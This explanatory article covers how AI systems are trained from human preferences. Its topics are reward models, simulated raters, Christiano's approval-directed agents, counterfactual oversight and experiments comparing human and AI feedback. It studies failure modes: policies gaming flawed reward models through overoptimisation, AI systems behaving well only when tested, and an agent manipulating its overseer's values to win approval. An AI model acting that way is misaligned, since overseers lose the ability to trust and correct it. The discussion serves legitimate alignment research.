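# Predicting Human Feedback in Advance When Training AI Systems from Preferences

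## How AI systems are trained on human preferences, and what stands in for the human

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's opinions of its output. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for what they want, such as a tactful reply or a clear summary. Most people can still read two replies and say which they prefer. Chatbot developers use RLHF, alongside other methods, to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions helpfully.

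Human raters are slow and expensive, and training requires far more judgements than they can supply. Developers therefore buy a limited number of human judgements and use a program to predict the rest. Most of the feedback in training is a prediction of what a person would have said, and incorrect predictions influence the system as much as correct ones.

### From a comparison to a trained system

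The method took its modern form when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps: collect feedback, fit a model of that feedback, and train the AI system against the model. The system being trained is usually called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. A chatbot's policy gives a probability to every possible reply to a prompt.

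Suppose a tenant's prompt asks for a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler. The policy, a language model that can already follow instructions, writes two letters, and a rater picks the better one. Many rating screens offer a scale, such as five points from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers mostly keep the direction of the choice and drop its strength. The winning letter may still be bad. Even if both letters cite a law that does not exist, the rater's choice is usable because it records which letter is less bad.

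The second step turns these choices into scores. A reward model is a model fitted to past human judgements that gives any new output a single number. In practice it is a large language model with a small extra layer that puts out the number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

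$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the first boiler letter scores 2.5 and the second 1.5, the difference is 1. Since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, the model predicts that a rater will choose the first letter about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other.

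Nobody knows the scores beforehand. The developers find them by adjusting the reward model until its predictions fit the choices that raters made. For each recorded comparison they compute a loss, a number that is large when the prediction was bad:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the letter with the 73% prediction and 1.31 if the rater chose the other letter. Fitting lowers the average loss over all comparisons by pushing the chosen output's score up and the rejected one's down. The push is stronger when the prediction gave the rater's choice a lower probability. In this example, it is 0.27 if the rater chose the letter with the 73% prediction and 0.73 if the rater chose the other.

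The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both letters' scores changes no prediction. Because raters compare replies to the same prompt, a score of 2.5 for a boiler letter and 1 for a poem doesn't mean the letter is the better piece of writing. The formula also puts all outputs on a single scale. If A scores one point above B, and B one point above C, then A must beat C 88% of the time, and the formula can account for a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A only as noise. Lambert calls such formulas a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". Christiano and colleagues already adjusted theirs by assuming that a rater answers at random one time in ten, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

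In the third step the policy writes replies to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's account of how it trained a family of language models, gives a concrete case. At every step the policy wrote eight replies to each of 128 prompts. The algorithm compared each reply's score with the average of its group of eight, then raised the probability of those above the average and lowered the rest. (Subtracting the average also removes the arbitrary constant in the scores.)

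Many developers add a brake. They subtract a penalty from the score that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the policy it started as:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. The brake is meant to limit overoptimisation, which is training so hard on a predicted score that the score rises while the real judgement of the replies gets worse. NVIDIA set $\beta$ to zero in this case and to 0.03 in the preference stage of the successor model, which it describes in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

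### Why developers predict most of the feedback

In principle, a person could score every output instead of a reward model. Christiano and colleagues ruled this out in 2017 because their programs needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. They asked people about less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment and used the reward model for the rest. That percentage and the prices below are now out of date. For one Atari game, 5,000 judgements took about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing cost about $25. The raters compared clips one or two seconds long and needed only three to five seconds for each pair.

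Human judgements have become more expensive with language tasks, and training now needs more of them. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* was fitted on 82,000 pairs and then scored roughly 819,000 replies over a run of about 800 steps. Its successor replaced single scores with comparisons between all pairs of 16 replies to a prompt, which makes 120 comparisons per prompt, 15,360 per step, and about 460,000 over a run of only 30 steps. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of a language model's judgement at under a cent. At those rates, human raters would have cost at least $460,000 for this single stage of training, and the language model less than $5,000.

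Delay may be a bigger obstacle than money. If a rater needed one minute per pair, a single step would take 256 hours of work, and the policy cannot take its next step until the judgements are in. Companies that sell human judgements deliver them in weekly batches, under contracts that may run for six weeks. Separating the reward model from the policy avoids this delay. As Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy can then keep training on outputs that nobody has labelled.

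When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code that must pass tests, nobody needs to predict a rater's judgment. NVIDIA removed mathematics and competitive programming from its preference stage for this reason. Some newer methods also skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on stored comparisons, but the policy must still implicitly predict what raters would choose on prompts they never saw.

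### Four stand-ins for the rater

A feedback predictor is anything that supplies a judgement in place of a human rater. The reward model is one of four kinds, which differ most in what developers fit them to, and so in how much they draw on data from real people.

A synthetic oracle has had none. It is a program that answers comparisons from a known scoring rule, and researchers use it in experiments instead of people. Christiano and colleagues built one for their Atari games: whenever the learning program asked which of two clips was better, the oracle at once named the clip that had earned more points in the game. Because the rule is known, researchers can measure exactly how close the trained policy comes to it. But an oracle of this kind never tires or changes its answer, so success with it is evidence about the learning method and hardly any about people. (Kaufmann and colleagues use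 "oracle" more broadly, for whoever or whatever answers the questions, human raters included.)

The reward model is trained partly on human judgements, usually pooled from many raters. Of the 82,000 answer pairs used to train the reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade*, about 46,000 came from two public datasets with human annotations, after the developers removed some 4,000 pairs that raters found about equal. Some of the rest needed no human comparison. The developers had one model answer the real prompt and another answer a slightly off-topic rewrite of it, then labelled the off-topic answer as the worse one.

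A simulated rater is a language model prompted or trained to judge outputs as a person would. If it is only prompted, it relies on written instructions and what its general training taught it about human taste. Anthropic pioneered this approach with Constitutional AI, in which a language model picks whichever of two replies better fits a principle from a written list. A more recent variant gives the judging model a rubric, which is a checklist for the particular prompt, often written by another language model. Other developers train the judge on human comparisons. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reasons in writing about the strengths and weaknesses of two replies before it scores and ranks them. The paper calls it a "generative reward model", and the distinction between simulated raters and reward models is small here, though a simulated rater reasons in writing before it judges instead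 of outputting only a number. Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while a language model's are consistent and biased. Noise averages out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias remains and the policy learns it.

A user simulator is a language model that plays the user's side of a conversation so that an assistant can practise multi-turn exchanges. NVIDIA produced about 700,000 practice conversations by having one copy of a model play the user and another play the assistant. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the most common kind is a language model instructed to act as a human user and not to be too detailed, which requires no human data. One variant starts with the opening message from a real conversation and generates the user's later messages itself, and another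 is given a random personality, such as that of an impatient user.

Other developers train the simulator to behave like real users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduces "user language models", which are trained to play a user with a stated aim and replace assistants told to act like users. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator trained on real conversations to predict the human's next message. Conversation logs seldom show why users say what they do or what they thought of the assistant's answer, so the developers added examples with notes on the user's reasoning. This gap matters because a predicted message doesn't settle whether the simulated user was satisfied, which still has to be judged. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the reward comes from either the simulator itself or a separate judging model. Both options rely on predicting what the user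 would say and what the user would think of the result, and both predictions can be wrong.

### What can go wrong with a forecast

Whether any of these predictors is good enough depends on three questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the other two.

One is accuracy on ordinary cases. Researchers set aside some human comparisons, fit the predictor on the rest, and count how often it picks the same output as the rater in the comparisons they set aside. This is the easiest of the three to measure but also the least demanding, because the test cases resemble those the predictor was fitted on.

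Another question is whether the predictor stays accurate once a policy trains against it. Suppose a reward model scores 99 replies in 100 sensibly but gives an absurdly high score to the remaining one, such as a reply that thanks the user twice. A test on ordinary replies would barely register the fault. During training, however, the policy will sooner or later produce such a reply and receive the high score, and the learning algorithm will make such replies more probable until they become usual. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers fitted a predictor and the cases on which they use it. Here training itself causes the shift, because it drives the policy towards whatever the predictor overrates. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model tends to be inaccurate on replies unlike those in its own data, and that the policy learns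 to produce just such replies.

How exposed a system is depends partly on when people give their judgements. Developers collect offline feedback in full before they train the policy. They collect online feedback during training, on the policy's latest output, so raters can see the double thank-yous and mark them down. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback online, having people compare clips while the program learned, and tested this against a version in which people made all their comparisons at the start. *Nemotron-Cascade* used offline feedback. Its reward model scored new replies at every step, but people had made all the judgements behind those scores before training began. The developers guarded against unfamiliar prompts by reusing prompts from the reward model's own data, but this cannot keep the replies familiar as the policy changes. Many projects fall in between and buy a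 new batch of comparisons after each round of training. Lambert reports a working assumption in the field that comparisons work best when the outputs come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

People may not have a settled judgement to predict. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each output has a score before anyone is asked about it, and that raters' answers scatter around that score. Casper and colleagues argue that preferences depend on context and shift over time, and that current methods treat disagreement between raters as noise. A pooled prediction of 50% for the two boiler letters could mean that nobody much cares which one goes out, or that half the raters insist on the firm letter and half on the polite one. A single tenant may also choose the firm letter today and regret it once the landlord has replied. A predictor that always matched the first choice would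 still miss the later judgement, and its developers could not learn from any number of further comparisons which of the two it should predict.

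## The case for predicting human feedback instead of asking for it

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games, has proposed that an AI system should predict what a person would conclude after thinking the matter through, and act on that prediction. This is a more demanding target than raters' first choices. On this view, prediction can save money and also supply a better judgement than the person would have had time to form.

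### Approval-directed agents

Christiano sets out the idea in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay about a person named Hugh and an AI agent named Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[\,R(a)\,]$$

Here $R(a)$ is the considered rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give action $a$, though he never has to give it. The expectation averages over Arthur's uncertainty about that rating.

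A goal-directed agent picks actions for their outcomes, so a goal-directed chess program plays moves that win. Arthur instead plays moves that Hugh would think good, and its play can be no better than "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". Christiano argues that this limit is less restrictive than it sounds, because the imaginary Hugh can do much more than the real one. He can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a second, with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate steps too small for anyone to supervise in practice, such as which line of play to examine next. If Arthur makes billions of these small choices and all of them are well considered, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh. The real Hugh can oversee many agents at once and still have free time.

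Christiano also expects such an agent to fail gently. If Hugh rated everything after a glance, Arthur would do sloppy work, and Hugh would soon notice. An agent with a wrongly specified goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide the mistake. But Christiano admits that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he misunderstands them, and that an agent that searches hard for high ratings may find those actions. He proposes using Hugh's predicted approval to choose the steps of the search as well as the final action. He writes that whether anyone can build a capable agent this way is "probably the most important follow-up question".

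Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. Suppose a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. For Arthur to take the detour, Hugh has to make the penalty for a collapse much larger than the penalty for needless caution. If Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for the detour in either case, the detour's expected rating is 0.995, which is higher than the 0.99 for driving across. The simple comparisons that developers usually collect don't directly record how large such a penalty should be.

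The words "at length" need a definition too, and Christiano doubts that longer is always better. After a very long period of reflection, a person might care less about the real world or become convinced that it is a simulation. He settles on a few hours, perhaps spent "sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". Developers could then ask a system that understands ordinary language how good Hugh would call this action, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. They can also give a real person a few hours and compare the answer with the prediction, which they couldn't do with a thousand years of reflection. Some ambiguity remains, because Hugh's answer might depend on which article he read first or how somebody framed the question, and "normal conditions" doesn't specify either.

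### A human in the counterfactual loop

Hugh's ratings are imaginary, so nothing in the scheme so far would reveal that Arthur predicts them badly. Christiano's remedy, in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, is to make the imaginary event happen now and then. For every decision, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The system predicts what a person would say about the decision if somebody asked.
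2. It acts on the prediction.
3. A random draw, like the toss of a very biased coin, settles whether anybody does ask. Christiano's example gives heads a chance of 0.001%.
4. On heads, the person receives the relevant background, takes as long as necessary and gives an answer, from which the predictor learns. On tails, nothing further happens.

A chance of 0.001% means one real consultation per 100,000 decisions, so a trading system that makes a million decisions a day would consult a person about ten of them. If each answer takes an hour of thought, two reviewers working eight-hour days could handle those ten, while reviewing every decision would take 125,000 reviewers.

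Random selection keeps the predictor honest because nothing distinguishes the decisions that people check from those they don't. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano has the draw come after the system has made its decision, so the system cannot take more care over the cases that somebody will review. If $e$ is the size of the predictor's error on a decision, then

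$$\mathbb{E}[\,e \mid \text{heads}\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,e\,]$$

Christiano calls this "a formal guarantee that there can't be any noticeable difference" between the cases used for training and the rest. An offline reward model has no such guarantee, because its training data come from an earlier policy's outputs. In the trading example, if the predictor misjudges 1% of decisions, it makes 10,000 errors a day, and the reviewers would come across one roughly every ten days. After 100 days and 1,000 consultations, they could estimate the error rate at 1%, plus or minus about 0.6 percentage points.

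The guarantee covers averages, which a rare disaster hardly affects. Suppose one decision in 100 million is ruinous. Each ruinous decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being selected for review, so after 1,000 of them there would be only a 1% chance that a reviewer had seen even one. It would take about 69,000 to raise that chance to 50%. A review would also come too late, because the system acts without waiting for the reviewer's answer.

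Christiano argues that a capable predictor doesn't need an example of every disaster. Someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them without ever having seen a box dropped. This is plausible, but it depends on the predictor's general understanding, and random sampling doesn't support it. Christiano also proposes two safeguards. First, in high-stakes situations Hugh should sometimes rate "consult Hugh" above every other action, even where Arthur already predicts him correctly, so that Arthur also asks when it is wrongly confident. Second, reviewers can look for the cases from which they would learn most. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, quotes him on choosing "the machine's most interesting and informative decisions", such as the first time a phone interrupts a call with a calendar alert. But these decisions aren't a random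 sample, so their error rate is a poor guide to the error rate elsewhere. A careful developer would therefore need to review a random sample as well as the informative cases.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the scheme in ordinary machine learning terms and adds the condition that the predictor must not influence the answer it will learn from. A reviewer who sees the forecast first may simply agree with it, which would make the forecast self-fulfilling. Dai also warns that a predictor facing an unfamiliar kind of case might perform very badly "while it's still adjusting". With ten answers a day to learn from, the predictor could take some time to adjust.

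Christiano argues that the chance of consulting people should not fall to zero, because weak predictors need the data and people who are never asked forget how to judge. To test whether prediction is good enough, he proposes recording the circumstances of a decision, letting people deliberate about it at leisure, and checking whether the AI system or a person deciding on the spot came closer to the result. If the AI system did, the objection to automating that kind of decision becomes much weaker.

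### Predicting a whole committee

The person in the loop could be a group, or in the extreme case a democracy, and consulting it can take a long time. One participant in an online debate about human oversight argued that an AI system could predict a committee's feedback instead. A committee that reviews the AI system's proposals is a physical system that takes in a proposal, discusses it and returns a verdict, so an AI system that is good at predicting physical systems can predict the verdict too. Before an important decision, it can treat the predicted verdict as the committee's feedback, and if the prediction is accurate, the members need not meet. The participant added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one, because an AI system can influence the members but cannot change what they would have said without that influence.

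The researchers on the other side agreed that people are inconsistent and that AI systems might become very good at predicting them. But checking whether the predictions are accurate takes human input. They thought some of it would have to continue, because values change and because an AI system that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. If evaluation showed that the predictions were accurate, they were willing to accept less human input.

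A committee is a physical system, which shows only that somebody could predict its decisions in principle. The weather is also a physical system, and forecasts of it are poor beyond a week or two. Still, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If a committee meets to judge one randomly chosen proposal in every 100,000, it supplies the evidence the critics ask for, and almost every decision rests on a prediction. The two sides would disagree about how often the committee should meet and who decides when the predictions are good enough.

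### Whether the agent would manipulate the person

Christiano claims that Arthur, which acts on its predictions of Hugh's approval, "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". This is because Arthur compares how Hugh would rate each action in the same state of mind. Suppose action X would put Hugh in a good mood and raise all his ratings by 0.2, but in any given mood he rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. In his usual mood he gives X 0.5 and Y 0.6, and in the good mood 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that maximises the rating it will actually receive chooses X, because it would get 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y. Arthur chooses Y whichever mood it expects. For this to work, Hugh must sometimes rate actions that Arthur didn't take.

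The protection is weaker against manipulation that reverses Hugh's preferences. Suppose Arthur could send Hugh a message that would convert him to a new set of values. Hugh as he is now rates sending it 0.1 and not sending it 0.9, and the converted Hugh does the opposite. If $p$ is the probability that Hugh has been converted by the time he gives his rating, the expected rating for sending is

$$0.1(1-p) + 0.9p$$

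When $p$ is above one half, this is higher than the expected rating for not sending. But $p$ depends on what Arthur will do. If Arthur predicts that it will send the message, it also predicts that Hugh will be converted and approve of it, so it sends the message.

Developers could define the rating as the one a person would give if the AI had not acted, so that the AI's message never reaches the person judging it. They could also restrict the AI to actions too small to contain a whole scheme. Both precautions suit a machine that moves boxes better than a chatbot, because a chatbot's actions are pieces of text, and a rater has to read a persuasive letter to rate it.

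### Simulated raters in AlpacaFarm

Christiano's essays did not specify how the predictor would work. Language models later made it possible to build one, and in 2023 two research groups measured the effects of replacing human raters with one. Their models are now several generations old, but their experimental designs are still instructive.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator that lets researchers try out training methods without paying people each time. They prompted OpenAI's models to choose the better of two answers and made 13 simulated raters, five from GPT-4, four from ChatGPT and four from an older model called Davinci003. The raters differed in the format of their instructions and the number of worked examples. One was told to favour long answers and another to favour short ones. When the raters produced training data, the team reversed a quarter of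 their choices at random to imitate people's inconsistency. An experiment that cost $3,150 with human raters cost $70 with simulated ones.

Before the random reversals, the simulated raters agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, and a fourth human did so 66% of the time. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, so the similar rates partly reflect how little people agree with each other on this task.

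A researcher who only wants to know which training method is best can tolerate many wrong judgments from simulated raters if the methods still come out in the right order. The team tested this by running training and evaluation twice, once with simulated raters supplying both the training data and the final evaluation, and once with people doing both. For the six of their own models that went through both versions, the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent models, giving a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation rises to 0.98 if outside systems such as GPT-4 are included, but those are easier to rank because their quality varies so much. The simulator was less reliable for choosing training settings. The best KL penalty was 0.02 with human data and 0.002 with simulated data, so a developer who copied the simulated setting would have used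 a penalty ten times too weak.

Reversing some of the simulated verdicts was crude but important. When Dubois and colleagues trained harder and harder against a reward model fitted to human choices, people liked the answers more for a while and then less, which is the usual pattern of overoptimisation. The noisy simulated raters reproduced this rise and fall. A single GPT-4 rater agreed with people about as often as the noisy pool did, but it rated the answers as improving throughout, so a researcher who relied on it would have trained far too long. The single rater was too consistent. Its verdicts differed from its own majority view about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy pool. The researchers suggest that inconsistent verdicts produce a worse reward model, which has more errors for training to exploit. The match is partly by design, though, because they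 chose a reversal rate of 25% as the lowest they tried that produced the decline.

Imitating human inconsistency makes a simulator useful for research but is a drawback when the simulator is used to train a product. When people compared models' outputs with Davinci003's, a model trained on human choices won 55% of the time, and one trained on the choices of a single GPT-4 rater won 50%. The model trained on a pool of simulated raters with human-like inconsistency won 43%, no better than the 44% it had scored before any preference training.

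### AI feedback against human feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested AI feedback by training pairs of models that differed only in whether human raters or PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, had labelled the comparisons used to train the reward model. PaLM 2 tended to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed it every pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results to cancel this bias. People then judged the trained models.

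Evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries of Reddit posts to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the rates were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and evaluators preferred the two kinds of model equally often in direct comparisons. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with 88% of replies rated harmless, against 76% with human feedback and 64% for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of label brought no improvement over human labels alone.

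The labeller achieved this even though it often disagreed with the raters. It matched their choices on about 70% of the harmlessness comparisons and 78% of the summary comparisons. The summary figure is slightly above the 73–77% at which people agree with one another, but Lee and colleagues had kept only the summary pairs on which the raters felt highly confident. A much smaller labeller agreed with the raters on just 63% of the summary pairs, yet evaluators still preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. One likely reason is that many of its mistakes were random and averaged out over thousands of labels.

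Another version comes close to Arthur's rule. Here no reward model stands between the labeller and the policy. The labeller reads each new reply and assigns a probability to every score from 1 to 10, and the reward, before rescaling, is the expected score:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

Evaluators preferred summaries from this method to those from the reward-model version 60% of the time when both used the same small labeller. Lee and colleagues suspect that a reward model goes "stale" as the policy's replies drift away from the data it was trained on, and that a labeller avoids this by rating the new replies directly. But the labeller predicts an immediate rating, not one made after the hours of thought that Christiano had in mind.

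The final judges in these experiments also gave immediate ratings, so the results show that AI feedback could match human feedback at producing replies that people liked when they read them. But for medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues still regarded trained human experts as the gold standard, because a policy can pick up the labeller's biases and amplify them.

### How developers use AI feedback now

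Anthropic's written principles now play a larger part in training than they did in the first version of Constitutional AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its model Claude. According to Anthropic, Claude uses this document to produce training data for future versions, including "rankings of possible responses", which human raters provide in RLHF. Unlike the earlier list, the new constitution explains the reasons for its principles, so that the model can apply them to cases its writers did not foresee.

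Anthropic still asks people for feedback. ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' policies, quotes the system card that Anthropic published with its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8. In the quoted passage, Anthropic describes engaging workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

Much of the research published in 2026 replaces the single verdict with a rubric, a checklist for a particular prompt. *Rubricon* (2026) used AI-written rubrics to train a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,204 prompts from a health benchmark. Another language model checked each reply against the rubric, and the result served as the reward. The test used rubrics written by human experts, and a language model graded the trained model's answers to 500 new prompts against them. The trained model scored higher than one trained on rubrics from the strongest competing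 method, and it still did when two other language models graded the answers.

Other projects use human judgement earlier, to train the AI judge. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) notes that rubric methods often still depend on reference answers or labelled comparisons. Some earlier methods took those labels from the most capable language models, so one simulated rater learned from another. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) instead uses stored human preference data to train a rubric writer and a judge in turn. It rewards each when the judge's separate scores for two replies rank them as people did.

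Another design combines both sources in one reward. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes how its developers trained a model to write rubrics for long research reports:

$$\text{reward} = \lambda_1 H + \lambda_2 M + F$$

Here $H$ rewards a rubric for scoring the report people preferred above the one they rejected, $M$ is a language model's rating of the rubric's quality, and $F$ checks the rubric's format. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the human comparisons count relative to the language model's rating. $H$ also relies on a language model to score the reports, but people's preferences determine which report should score higher.

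## The case for asking people throughout training

A rubric or AI judge fitted to stored human comparisons can learn only from outputs that people have seen. Training then changes the policy's outputs, and a predictor that was accurate at the start may be wrong about the new ones. On this view, developers have to keep asking people throughout training.

### Why a predictor goes out of date

As training moves the policy towards outputs unlike any that raters saw, a problem known as distribution shift, the predictor has to extrapolate scores for these outputs. The policy then learns from unreliable scores.

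Answer length gives a simple example. Suppose raters compare answers of 50 to 200 words and tend to prefer the longer one, because short answers leave things out. An answer's real score rises by one point per 100 words up to 400 words, then falls by half a point per 100 words as readers lose patience. A developer who fits a straight line to the raters' choices gets

$$r(L) = \frac{L}{100}$$

where $L$ is the length in words.

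| Length in words | Predicted score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 |
| 800 | 8 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 20 | −4 |

The line is exactly right within the range that raters saw. It correctly predicts that a 200-word answer beats a 50-word one 82% of the time. Training against the line makes answers longer, which people like up to 400 words. Beyond that, the predicted score keeps rising while the real one falls. People would choose a 2,000-word answer over a 200-word one in only about one of every 400 comparisons, but the line predicts that they would almost always choose it.

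A test on held-out comparisons would miss the fault, because those answers also run from 50 to 200 words. A million more comparisons of the same kind would produce the same line. But a few comparisons between 400-word and 800-word answers would expose it, because the line predicts that the longer answer will win 98% of the time, and people would prefer it only 12% of the time. A developer who suspected a problem with length could write long answers to test for it, but asking people about the policy's current output also catches faults that nobody suspected.

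*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, calls this loss of accuracy a reward-model generalisation gap. If $A(\pi)$ is the share of comparisons that the predictor gets right on outputs from policy $\pi$, one way to write the gap is

$$\text{gap} = A(\pi_{\text{data}}) - A(\pi_{\text{trained}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ wrote the outputs that raters compared. According to the analysis in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), more comparisons of the familiar kind can improve the predictor on familiar outputs, while comparisons closer to the trained policy's own outputs can reduce the mismatch. The analysis doesn't say how a developer should divide a budget between the two.

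### Early feedback in Pong

Christiano and colleagues tested the timing of feedback in their 2017 experiments. In the normal version, they collected some comparisons before training and the rest during it, at a falling rate. For the Atari games, 500 of the 5,500 comparisons showed an untrained player, and the rate halved after the first five million frames. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones had enough influence.

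In the altered version, all the comparisons came at the beginning, and the program performed poorly. In Pong, a simple tennis game, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers attributed this to the reward model capturing only part of the real goal. This makes sense for Pong, because an untrained player misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so early clips contain plenty of evidence about losing points and little about winning them. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback needs to be "intertwined" with learning.

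In this test, however, a synthetic oracle gave all the answers instead of people, as it did in the matching robotics test, which used 700 comparisons per task. The experiment therefore tests timing rather than human judgement, and careless raters could not have caused the endless rallies.

### Summaries and writing style

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, made a similar comparison with real raters and OpenAI's GPT-2 language model. Raters chose the best of four outputs. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one in a happy style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles.

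For the online version, the team set a schedule for the number of labels it needed before each practice episode $n$:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

$N_0$ is the number of labels at the start, $N$ the total, and $N_\pi$ the number of episodes (two million). If a developer starts with 10,000 labels and wants 60,000 in all, the formula requires 47,500 by the halfway point. Raters therefore answer most of the questions early, when the policy is changing from its starting point, but some remain for the end. If raters fell behind the schedule, training paused. The team refitted the reward model 19 times during training.

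Collecting labels during training made little difference to style. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline models tied on happy continuations, and the online model won 52% of the comparisons on descriptive ones. On summarization, with 60,000 labels each, raters preferred the online model's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts.) The offline model's summaries were often inaccurate.

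Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may differ because they need little data. A language model has already learned what happy writing looks like, so a few thousand comparisons are enough to train it to produce the style raters want. A summary can go wrong in more ways, and some of them may appear only after training has changed how the model writes.

The result for summaries is less solid than it looks, because training runs vary a lot and the team could not afford to repeat them with human raters. In the same evaluations, for 60% of Reddit posts, a model trained on 30,000 labels beat one trained on 60,000. Extra labels should not make a model worse, so chance differences between runs may be nearly as large as the advantage of online feedback.

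### New comparisons in rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of an early chatbot, supports the same conclusion. The team found that its reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a lack of excellent replies in the data. So it trained the best policy it could, had people compare that policy's replies, refit the reward model on the old and new comparisons together, and repeated the process.

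To check whether this helped, the team trained two models with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came from its base dataset, which contained mostly replies from models not yet trained on feedback. The other was drawn equally from the base dataset, from replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and from replies by policies already trained on feedback. Raters clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. Its replies were both better and newer, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

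Meta also collected feedback in rounds. For *Llama 2* (2023), it gathered more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it ran six rounds of training. In each round, it collected new comparisons of the latest models' replies and fitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth in every setup. For most methods, the gains flattened after about three rounds. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest batch or a sample of all the batches.

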